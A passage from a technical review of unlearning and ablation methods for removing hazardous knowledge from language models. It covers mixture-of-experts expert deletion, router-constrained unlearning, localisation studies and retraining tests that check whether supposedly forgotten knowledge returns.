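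Setting A's output to zero is different from deleting A, because the router would still select A and the layer would add only 0.27 times B's output. To imitate deletion without changing any weights, researchers can set A's logit to −∞ before the router selects experts, as Jin and colleagues do when they train a model to work without certain experts.

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that compute the weights over all experts before selecting any. In such a model, experts A and B would have weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and deleting A would give B and C weights of 0.67 and 0.24. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of which experts the router selects.

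### Whether experts correspond to subjects

If each expert handled one subject, a developer could delete the virology expert and keep the rest. Routing does depend partly on subject. When Zhuang and colleagues ran WMDP's forget texts through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which routes each token to six of 64 available experts per layer, around six to nine experts in each layer received most of the tokens.

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports at least one mathematics expert in each of ten models. For each model, the study identified the expert most associated with the wording of mathematics questions and activated it while the model answered them. This could improve performance by 3% to 45%. But the result shows only that the expert helps with mathematics, and the model might still perform well without it.

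Experts may not match subjects at all. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that an expert usually serves a collection of narrow, unrelated patterns. One expert might handle gene names, French past tenses and closing brackets, while other experts handle the rest of biology. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) agrees that experts specialise, but finds that the router's groupings of texts need not match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for this.

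*What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes domain experts, which the router prefers for a subject, from driver experts, which change the model's performance on that subject when disturbed, though an expert can be both. A developer who wants to remove an ability needs to identify the driver experts, and counting how often the router selects each expert does not reliably do this.

Deleting the wrong expert can also ruin the model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identified a few experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 whose removal made the models produce repetitive output and lose their reasoning ability. It found the same experts whether the text was general English, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code. Ablation has to spare these experts, like the critical neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots suspected in Llama 2.

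### Switching experts off

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, switched experts off to remove single facts. They used two models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each with about 6,000 experts in total. Both models could answer some questions, such as which species people first associate with making stone tools, in some languages but not others. They looked for experts that received more weight in the languages where the model answered correctly.

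To avoid picking experts that do general work, the researchers ignored the first and last few layers, excluded about 5% of experts because the model used them heavily for many questions, and subtracted each expert's average weight in each language. They then kept up to 25 experts per question that passed a statistical test and met a minimum difference in weight. To switch an expert off, they replaced its logit with the lowest in the layer, so that the router selected others.

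When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off about 20 experts, or 0.3% of the total, the models no longer answered correctly in just over 40% of cases. That is a large effect for so few experts, but the models still answered correctly in most cases. The researchers conclude that these models store knowledge redundantly and spread it widely. Their method requires facts that a model recalls in only some languages, and they expect facts that it knows in every language to be stored even more redundantly.

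The researchers chose a new set of experts for every question, which would not scale to removing a whole field of knowledge. Removing 300 facts would mean deleting all 6,000 experts if no two facts shared one. Any sharing makes it more likely that deleting the experts for one fact will affect others.

Engineers also delete experts to save memory, and their results show that abilities decline unevenly. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) warns that the sample of text used to rank experts can affect which ones are chosen, and that pruning may harm some capabilities more than others. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. After REAP, a method that removes whole experts, was used to remove a quarter of the experts in GLM-4.7-Flash, the model's score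 on CMMLU, a Chinese test of general knowledge, fell from 72.2% to 55.4%. Performance fell less on tasks that require writing an answer, such as programming. This is weak evidence that deliberate removal would work, because nobody had tried to remove knowledge of Chinese subjects and most of it remained.

Jin and colleagues considered zeroing the experts that hazardous texts activate more than general texts do, but say this would severely damage general capability. They instead train additional experts to hold the hazardous knowledge, then delete those experts.

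### Domain neurons inside many experts

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unit of specialisation is the neuron rather than the expert. They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) × ‖b‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation on a token, *p* is the weight the router gives to its expert (zero if the router did not select it), and ‖b‖ is the length of the neuron's output weight vector. The sum runs over all tokens in a sample from one domain. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on a token, its expert has a weight of 0.27, and its output weight vector has length 2, the neuron adds a vector of length 3 × 0.27 × 2 = 1.62 at that token.

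Researchers ranked the neurons in six models on nine samples of text: one of code, and two each for chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, one multiple-choice and one written. Among the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74%, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

These neurons are concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were in the top 6.25% for only one of the nine samples. For each sample, 13–23% of experts held an unusually large share of these neurons, 66–83% in total. The router also tended to send more of the matching text to those experts. This may explain why studies of whole experts disagree, since an expert can have noticeably more mathematics neurons than others do and still contain many neurons for other subjects. Deleting that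 expert would remove both kinds and leave the mathematics neurons in other experts untouched.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these neurons by zeroing the top 10% for one domain at a time, wherever they were in the model. With its code neurons zeroed, no model scored above 0.40% on HumanEval or MBPP, two tests of writing short programs. Qwen3.5 fell from 98.2% to zero on HumanEval. Zeroing either set of mathematics neurons left every model at 1.06% or less on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and at 7.60% or less on the harder MATH-500. When the researchers instead zeroed the 10% of neurons that mattered least across all domains, scores on these four tests stayed within five points of the original. Zeroing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any task.

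These drops are much larger than those from selective pruning in dense models, but they do not show that the removal was selective, because Zhou and colleagues report each edited model's scores only on tasks from the ablated domain. A model without its code neurons may also be unable to do mathematics, or may produce nonsense on every subject. The neurons they zeroed included some that other domains also use heavily.

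Low coding scores are weak evidence that a model has lost programming ability specifically. General damage can produce the same scores, because a program with one serious error fails its test. When the researchers removed a random quarter of the neurons in Qwen3, its scores on HumanEval, MBPP and MATH-500 also fell to 0.61% or less.

Removing a model's most active neurons for a subject does not always destroy the model. Zeroing the neurons that Qwen3.5 used most for written Chinese lowered its score on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, only from 84.4% to 76.8%. Zeroing the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered the score to 37.4%. The gap suggests that part of what the second ablation removed was the ability to handle the question format, as with the heads that copied answer letters in Chinchilla.

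In one case, ablating Qwen1.5-MoE's neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised its score from 14.6% to 46.4% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The edited model mostly answered yes or no, which is more often right but requires no medical knowledge.

### Retraining one expert

Another approach keeps every expert but applies unlearning mainly to the experts most involved with the forget set. Zhuang and colleagues developed it after finding that ordinary unlearning did unusual damage to mixture-of-experts models. When they applied gradient ascent to all the weights of Qwen1.5-MoE, its WMDP score fell from 41.9% to 29.5%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.8% to 33.9%.

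They traced the problem to the router. As unlearning went on, the experts that the router selected for the forget texts overlapped less and less with the original selection. A change in routing can raise the loss on those texts without altering the experts that hold the knowledge. In the earlier example, lowering A's logit from 2 to −2 would replace A with C on every such token and leave A's weights intact. Unlearning then changes C's weights and damages whatever C normally does, even though C may have had nothing to do with the hazardous material.

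Freezing a router's weights does not stop it from selecting different experts. Its selection also depends on the residual stream, and changing experts in earlier layers alters that stream.

Their method, SEUF (Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework), begins by averaging the weight that the router gives each expert over a sample of forget texts. It selects the expert with the highest average in the whole model and trains only that expert and its row in the router, about 0.06% of all weights. An extra term in the loss, the anchor loss, keeps the router from avoiding it:

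anchor loss = Σ (gᵢ − aᵢ)²

The target aᵢ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others in its layer. SEUF works with any unlearning objective. On Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU alone reduced accuracy to 26.1% on WMDP and 35.6% on MMLU. With SEUF added, accuracy was 25.4% on WMDP and 53.5% on MMLU.

Using more experts made the side effects worse. At about the same level of forgetting in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU was 51.0% with one expert, 46.5% with six in the same layer and 25.7% with six in different layers. Including four shared experts was also harmful, since every token passes through them.

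Changing one expert out of more than a thousand may not remove a field of knowledge, even if the model's score on that field falls. When Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite as a control, the WMDP score fell to 27.2%, slightly lower than the 28.6% they got with the most relevant expert. MMLU was 51.8% with the random expert and 54.2% with the most relevant one. In Qwen1.5-MoE, using a random expert was much less effective, leaving WMDP at 35.1%. The DeepSeek result shows that a low WMDP score need not mean the knowledge was in the altered expert. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, so altering a single expert might simply disrupt the layers after it on hazardous texts.

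### Constraining the router

Zhu and colleagues tested whether knowledge survives in experts that the router has learned to avoid. In a test they call expert forcing, they made unlearned models use the experts that the original router had selected for each question. Expert forcing raised accuracy on WMDP from 26% to 37% in models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, and from 25% to 33% in models unlearned with SEUF. Part of the apparent forgetting therefore came from rerouting, even with SEUF's anchor loss.

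Their own method, GRIP, limits how unlearning can change the router. Each expert has a row of weights in the router, and GRIP restricts the change Δ to that row using texts from the retain set:

- if the router originally selected the expert for input *x*, then Δ · x = 0
- if it did not, then Δ · x must stay below the expert's margin, the gap between its logit and the lowest logit among the selected experts

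Suppose the token in the first example came from the retain set. The logits of A and B could not change. C's logit is 0 and the lowest selected logit is 1, so C's logit could rise, but by less than 1, and D's by less than 2. This would keep A and B selected. To hold the selected experts' logits fixed, GRIP uses a projection like the one for ablating a direction, which removes the part of each proposed router change that would affect those logits on retain inputs. The experts' own weights can change freely.

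A faster version runs unlearning without constraints, then calculates new router weights that restore the original logits on retain texts as closely as possible. It takes 1.21 times as long as ordinary unlearning, while enforcing the constraints at every step takes 1.71 times as long.

Zhu and colleagues measured routing stability as the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning, divided by the number selected at either time. Replacing the pair A and B with B and C gives 1/3. They trained each version of Qwen3-30B-A3B until it had forgotten roughly the same amount. With RMU as the unlearning objective, the results were:

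| Method | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | Retained material (%) | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 26 | 35 | 0.43 |
| Router weights frozen | 26 | 32 | 0.57 |
| SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 |
| GRIP, during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 |
| GRIP, afterwards | 28 | 66 | 0.99 |

GRIP's main benefit is that the model keeps more of its other abilities. Zhu and colleagues also claim that GRIP erases the knowledge rather than hiding it, because expert forcing raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. Putting five example questions in the prompt raised it to 28%, compared with 38% for ordinary unlearning and 33% for SEUF.

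These results support only the narrower claim that GRIP does not rely much on rerouting. Expert forcing restores the original choice of experts but not their original weights, so it would miss knowledge that the altered experts still hold and that brief retraining could bring back. The constraints apply only to retain texts, so unlearning can still reroute hazardous texts. Zhu and colleagues argue that it can do so only to a limited extent, because both kinds of text use the same router weights.

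GRIP is also meant to reproduce the original model's routing. A model trained on filtered data would probably have developed different routing, because the original router learned partly from the hazardous texts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the difference to matter more when the forget set is large or closely related to the retain set.

### Protecting the experts that forget

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, identify a different cause of the damage. Most unlearning methods raise the loss on forget texts while keeping it low on retain texts, with a coefficient λ for the relative strength of the second aim. But an expert receives training signals only from tokens that the router sends to it. The signal that reaches an expert is therefore

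−(forget frequency × average forget gradient) + λ × (retain frequency × average retain gradient)

where each frequency is the share of tokens in that set for which the router selects the expert. Suppose the router selects an expert for 40% of forget tokens and 2% of retain tokens. Forgetting then has 20 times as much influence there, relative to retention, as in an expert that both sets use equally. A developer could raise λ for the whole model, but this would hold back forgetting in experts that retain texts already protect.

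TRACE changes only experts with unusually high forget frequencies, which it selects using a standard rule for outliers. It then gives more weight to retain tokens that pass through those experts, so that each expert's weighted retain frequency comes closer to its forget frequency.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE lowered the average score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity from 53.9% to 27.1%, while MMLU fell only from 59.5% to 58.2%. SEUF lowered the WMDP average to 26.1%, but it also lowered MMLU to 49.2%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, TRACE lowered WMDP slightly further than SEUF, to 26.4% compared with 28.3%, and left MMLU ten points higher than SEUF did.

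Most of this improvement came from choosing which experts to train. Even without extra weight on retain tokens, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 57.3% on MMLU, compared with 23.0% when the same objective could change the whole model. Reweighting added 0.9 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.1 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It mattered more when Xie and colleagues made Qwen3-30B-A3B forget the text of the Harry Potter books. With reweighting, the score on related material that the model was meant to retain rose from 55.2 to 66.0. The original model scored 62.5, so the model had also learned something new from the retain set.

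TRACE's results are evidence against Zhuang and colleagues' finding that changing one expert works best. Their comparison used gradient ascent, and that objective, rather than the number of experts, may have caused the harm they saw when they added experts. Xie and colleagues think one expert is too few to change when the knowledge is spread over several, because unlearning then has to alter that expert more drastically to reach the same score. Neither method deletes the experts it changes, so low WMDP scores don't establish how much hazardous knowledge remains in those experts or in the untouched ones.

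## Whether a capability's location can be found

Every targeted ablation depends on the assumption that the parts measured as most important hold the capability. In selective pruning, for instance, researchers assume that neurons far more active on code than on other text hold most of a model's programming ability. The search for such parts is called localisation. It can fail because the measurement identifies the wrong parts, or because the capability is not concentrated in a small set of parts.

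### Causal tracing and editing

Causal tracing is a method for locating single facts. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noised prompt again, but at one token they copy in the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

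effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p intact − p noised)

If copying in the layers around layer 6 raises the probability to 0.5, the effect there is 0.54.

An editing method called ROME relies on this measurement. It overwrites a fact by changing the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, it edits layer 6 by default, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are largest in the early layers.

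Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts how successfully individual facts can be edited. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace the answers with false ones, editing at nine different layers. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of editing it there was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. It should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

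ROME's edits rarely failed, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from the last layer. The high scores still suggest that edits can work far from where the tracing effect peaks, since for many facts the peak was well away from layer 6, for example in layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact. Tracing was related to success in only one of them, which starts from a noised prompt as tracing does, and even there the choice of layer mattered much more.

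A successful edit is not good evidence that a capability's location has been found. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example in which the evidence from edits looks strong but the localisation clearly fails.

### Unlearning in the right place and in a random place

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on questions about fictitious authors, then made the models forget a tenth of the material. To do this, they selected 10% of the feed-forward neurons with each of three published localisation methods and retrained only those neurons' output weights. For comparison, they did the same with a random 10%.

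Each attempt's score measured how much the model retained as it forgot more, with higher scores for better trade-offs. In Llama, the random neurons scored 0.529 and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo, the random neurons scored 0.582 and the methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

The three methods might have chosen the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right ones. They first trained a model only on the material to be retained. They then trained it on the material to be unlearned, updating only the output weights of a random 10% of neurons, which therefore had to hold the new facts. They ran unlearning once on exactly those neurons and once on a different random 10%. Across 16 comparisons, covering four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, they found no significant difference between the two sets of neurons (the smallest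 p-value was 0.31).

This is possible because a feed-forward block's output is a sum. Suppose a neuron that holds a forgotten fact adds (3, 6) to the residual stream, and another neuron has an activation of 2 on the same text. Changing the second neuron's output weights by (−1.5, −3) cancels the first neuron's contribution without altering the first neuron. When Lee and colleagues trained each block to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never seen the forgotten facts, the wrong neurons reproduced those outputs about as well as the right ones.

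Lee and colleagues measured what the models answered but did not test whether the facts came back after further retraining, so the experiment does not show that the wrong neurons are just as good for removing knowledge. Cancelling a contribution leaves the fact in the weights. Ablation can delete contributions but, unlike retraining, cannot add new ones to cancel them. Deleting a random 10% of neurons would leave most of the facts in place, so a developer who ablates needs the right location more than one who retrains.

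### LACUNA: data in known weights

In an ordinary model, nobody can check a localisation method against the true location. Comparing it with a second method would only show whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the information will be stored before training the model on it.

The researchers used 1,200 profiles of fictional people, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the token lookup table, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of profiles and ordinary text. Training on ordinary text could change any weight, but training on a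 profile could change only the weights assigned to its group. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise the profiles reliably.

Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the weights an unlearning method should change are known, and they make up 15% of the eligible weights. Each weight gets a score based on how the method changed it. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside the target. A method that changes weights indiscriminately has a precision of 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the scoring most favourable to each method.

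They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit is a successor to ROME that also tries to protect unrelated facts, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts to train, and SimNPO trains the whole model to make the forgotten answers less likely. A fourth method, OracleGrad, knows which weights hold the forget set and changes only those, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. When the smaller model had to forget email addresses and retain another kind of data, the results were:

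| Method | Forgotten answers still correct (%) | Retained answers correct (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

The first two columns give the share of answer tokens that the model predicted correctly. Precision was almost the same for the other kinds of data and for the larger model, where no method except OracleGrad exceeded 0.516. OracleGrad's precision is high by construction, so the important comparison is how well it forgets. It forgot email addresses better than the other methods did in the smaller model. In the larger model, MemFlex matched it despite a precision of 0.500, with the model correctly predicting 1.6% of the tokens it was meant to forget and 100% of those it was meant to retain.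 Good scores on outputs are therefore weak evidence that a method changed the right weights.

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data by fine-tuning the unlearned models to answer questions about other synthetic people, whose details the models had memorised but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked email addresses from many profiles, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked them from fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked them from the fewest. This suggests that changing the right weights erases information that other methods only hide.

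The numerical data fit this explanation less well. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's precision was near chance. After unlearning with MemFlex, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked no phone numbers. The larger model also leaked less in general, but the researchers do not know whether unlearning removed more of its data or their attack was too weak for it. The same profiles mostly leaked with SimNPO and OracleGrad, so some data may be harder to remove.

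The comparison also doesn't show how much of OracleGrad's advantage comes from knowing the location, because the other methods use different training objectives. Running OracleGrad's objective on a random 15% of the weights would isolate the effect of location. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found no benefit from knowing the location in the models' answers, but they did not try to recover the facts.

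The low precision scores also partly reflect how LACUNA places its data. Its target weights are scattered at random through nearly every matrix, so a method that selects whole layers or modules cannot separate them from their neighbours. Measuring precision only within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had selected did not improve their scores. Ablating neurons or heads could not isolate such weights either. In early trials, Boglioni and colleagues also confined data to complete heads and neurons, and the models memorised it about equally well. A test built on those models would be more informative about ablation.

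### Where a model looks facts up

The strongest evidence for localisation comes from studying what a part of the model does instead of how much it affects the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) built on earlier work on how models recall which sport an athlete plays. Some feed-forward layers add information about the sport to the residual stream at the position of the athlete's name. Later parts extract that information and turn it into an answer at the end of the prompt.

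Causal tracing and similar methods rank a model's parts by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the parts involved in extraction. Damaging those parts would stop the model from answering in the usual way, but the sport would remain in the residual stream, where other parts could use it.

To find the lookup layers, they trained linear classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the residual stream after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then retrained different sets of components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup, output-based and random sets contained the same number of weights.

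Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40% more often than after edits to any other set of parts. The researchers also retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when they had used causal tracing to choose which parts to edit, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. After edits to parts chosen for their effect on the output, the classifiers could also still identify the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy.

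Guo and colleagues also ran a version closer to ablation, setting selected weights to zero without training any. When the number of zeroed weights was equal, zeroing those in the lookup layers again gave more robust results.

However, their relearning result comes from only one task. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, relearning was uninformative, because a model that relearns the sport for half of the players can guess it for the rest. On a broader collection of facts, the model relearned almost nothing, whichever parts they had edited. The result is good evidence about one kind of fact, but little evidence about a field such as virology or a skill such as programming.

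Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about ablation in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They looked for individual weight vectors that encode a concrete concept by checking which words each vector promotes. Ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors. But the benchmark consists of hundreds of concepts for which they had already found such a vector, so it does not show how many concepts have one.

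### Knowledge that shares its parts

Even when a capability has been located correctly, it may not be possible to remove it cleanly if other abilities depend on the same components. Entanglement is the extent to which two kinds of knowledge share structure in a network. It differs from localisation. A skill could depend on only ten neurons, but if everything else the network does also depends on them, ablating them would cause more collateral damage than ablating thousands of neurons that serve only that skill.

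Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the effect of entanglement by varying only the model. They trained six small models (254 million parameters each) on English Wikipedia. For the final 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps, they used a form of gradient routing that steers what the model learns from biology articles into one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. They used this procedure only to separate biology from other subjects, and did not delete those parts afterwards. They confirmed the separation with three measures of the final layer's activations, which changed most between 40% and 60%.

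They then applied the same unlearning methods to all six models, without using any information about where the biology was stored. They stopped once a model's loss on biology rose slightly above that of a model trained without biology articles. When the models had forgotten equal amounts of biology, performance on other subjects had fallen about four times less in the most separated models than in the most entangled one, under both RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent. Under a third method, which pushes all the weights away from their original values, the drop was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped.

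This is better evidence than earlier comparisons that changed the data or the unlearning method, but it does not fully isolate entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. It both separated biology knowledge from other knowledge and concentrated it in a few parts of the model, and either change could have made unlearning easier.

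Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show how entanglement affects pruning in networks small enough to study closely. Each network receives a string of zeros and ones. The first six digits indicate which of six three-digit groups later in the string to check, and the network must determine whether the selected digits contain an odd number of ones. One skill is checking groups 1 to 3 together, and another is checking groups 4 to 6 together. The two skills use separate digits, so a designer could easily give each its own neurons.

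The trained networks were not divided this way. Michaud and colleagues measured how much ablating each neuron changed the loss on the first skill, then deleted neurons starting with the least important. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore the first skill with 1,000 steps of further training, too few to learn it from scratch. Part of the second skill was often recoverable too, but in some networks the procedure removed it completely. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, so a location found in one network may not exist in another with the same architecture and training data.

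They could, however, create the separation that training had not produced. They trained the network further on the first skill and added a penalty:

total loss = loss on the wanted skill + λ × Σ ‖θ‖

Here θ is the list of one neuron's weights, ‖θ‖ is its length, and the sum runs over all neurons. A neuron with weights (3, 4) adds 5 to the sum, and a neuron adds nothing only if all its weights are zero. The penalty therefore favors removing whole neurons. After this training, the researchers could prune much more, and the second skill was robustly gone.

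Another of their experiments suggests why some skills are hard to remove separately. Networks learned to judge 16 digits at once in 27 of 40 attempts if they also trained on the four groups of four digits that make up the 16. Without that training, all 40 attempts failed. The network may solve the four small problems in its first layer and combine the answers in its second. If so, most of what the larger skill needs also serves the smaller ones. The researchers stress that the task is contrived, and real skills may depend on each other less strongly.

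### Locations that move

A correct map of a capability's location can become outdated when the model is trained further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and repeatedly mapped which weight matrices each task relied on. The set of important matrices changed substantially during training, even for tasks the models had already mastered. It changed more in attention blocks than in feed-forward blocks.

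The researchers then compared three ways to train on arithmetic while preserving performance on science questions: training all the weights, only 800 matrices that their map marked as important, or only 800 random ones. Both restricted versions beat full training, but the mapped matrices were not clearly better than the random ones. The researchers got much better results when they made a map after a full round of fine-tuning and used it to choose which matrices to train from the start.

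This makes results that favour localisation harder to interpret. *CLUE* (2025), co-written by several of the same researchers, reports that unlearning methods which first locate the relevant weights preserve far more of a model's other abilities than methods that train all the weights. But if training fewer weights helps by itself, only a comparison with training randomly chosen weights can show that the location mattered.

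Chen and colleagues compared unlearning that trains the mapped matrices with unlearning that trains random ones. On WMDP biology, training the mapped matrices lowered accuracy to 26.4%, compared with 28.4% for random ones, and kept accuracy on science questions slightly higher (45.7% against 44.1%). For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, which relies mainly on attention, the two methods reduced the skill almost equally, to 4.5% and 4.8%. Chen and colleagues call the apparent success of localisation on knowledge an illusion, because it depends on feed-forward circuits moving slowly. But slow movement helps a developer who wants to remove knowledge of biology, because the map stays accurate for longer.

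A capability's location can shift during training. This matters if the developer maps a pretrained model and then ablates the fine-tuned version, or fine-tunes the model between rounds of pruning to repair damage. It doesn't matter if no training takes place between mapping and ablation. The safest course is to make a new map after each round of training. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly treats evidence about location as one input to the choice of which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change later.

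### Poor methods or no compact location

These failures may occur because current methods search in the wrong places, in which case better methods could make clean removal possible in existing models. They may instead occur because many capabilities have no compact location to find. Developers would then have to change how they train models to make clean removal possible.

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that the methods are at fault. Choosing parts by their role in recall worked much better than choosing them by their effect on the output, in the same models and with the same number of weights. The results of Hase and colleagues fit this explanation, because causal tracing is one of the output-based methods that did badly. LACUNA's scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because its scattered targets are unlike anything that methods for finding layers or heads could select.

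The case for the other explanation is strongest for broad abilities. Michaud and colleagues knew exactly what their networks had to compute and measured the effect of ablating every neuron, yet they often found no way to remove one ability without damaging others. In larger models, in-context learning can depend on a hundred or more heads. Switching off the experts most associated with a single fact usually did not remove that fact. Boglioni and colleagues themselves doubt that ordinary models always store memories locally, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parts of the model during training.

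The experiments by Lee and colleagues support each explanation less strongly than they first appear to. The researchers knew where the facts in their experiments were located. They showed that a model can stop giving an answer without any change to the weights that hold it.

Better search methods therefore seem most likely to help locate facts that a model recalls through a recognisable lookup stage. Programming or virology as a whole is less likely to have a compact location, though nobody has tried the lookup approach on anything so broad. A failed search in an ordinary model can't show that a capability has no compact location, because the method may have missed it.

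## Testing removal by retraining

Suppose an ablated model can no longer answer most of 1,000 questions about virology. A developer trains it for a few minutes on 50 virology papers, and its score returns to where it was before the ablation. The papers could not have taught it most of the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. If the score stays low, the knowledge may be gone, but the training may also have been too weak to bring it back, or the ablation may have damaged the model too much for it to learn.

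### Training on some facts and testing on others

A score restored by retraining is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the retraining taught the model very little. To ensure this, Deeb and Roger choose independent facts and split them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V. Training on T should not teach the model the facts in V, but it can undo the effect of unlearning on both sets. They call this procedure retraining on T.

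They removed three kinds of knowledge from Llama 3 8B: the years of 20th-century events, several groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions, leaving out those that tested skills or shared information. In each case, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The unlearning used plain sentences and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, because a model that has lost a fact should fail in either format. They measured

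recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three kinds of knowledge, in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Retraining the original model as well accounts for any gain from practice with the question format.

Lucky guesses raise the recovery rate. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, a model that guesses at random among four options would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Measured above chance, that is 81% of the original model's score, which is still most of the knowledge.

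The results were different for facts that the researchers had taught the model themselves. They fine-tuned it on the birthdays of invented people and then made it forget those birthdays. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods, about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove because they are stored more superficially than facts learned in pretraining, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, studies that remove freshly taught facts, such as the one on fictitious authors by Lee and colleagues, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

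Deeb and Roger also used the invented birthdays to check the test itself. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T, so knowing some birthdays hardly helps with the others. In another check, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some by training only the second half, so the first half must still have contained them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

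The test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because undoing the change for one fact would not undo it for the others. Some ablations might work this way. For example, Bandarkar and colleagues switched off a different set of experts for each question.

### What a control changes

Suppose an ablation lowers a model's accuracy on biology questions from 65% to 30%, and brief retraining raises it to 58%. The share of the loss that returned is

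(58 − 30) / (65 − 30) = 0.8

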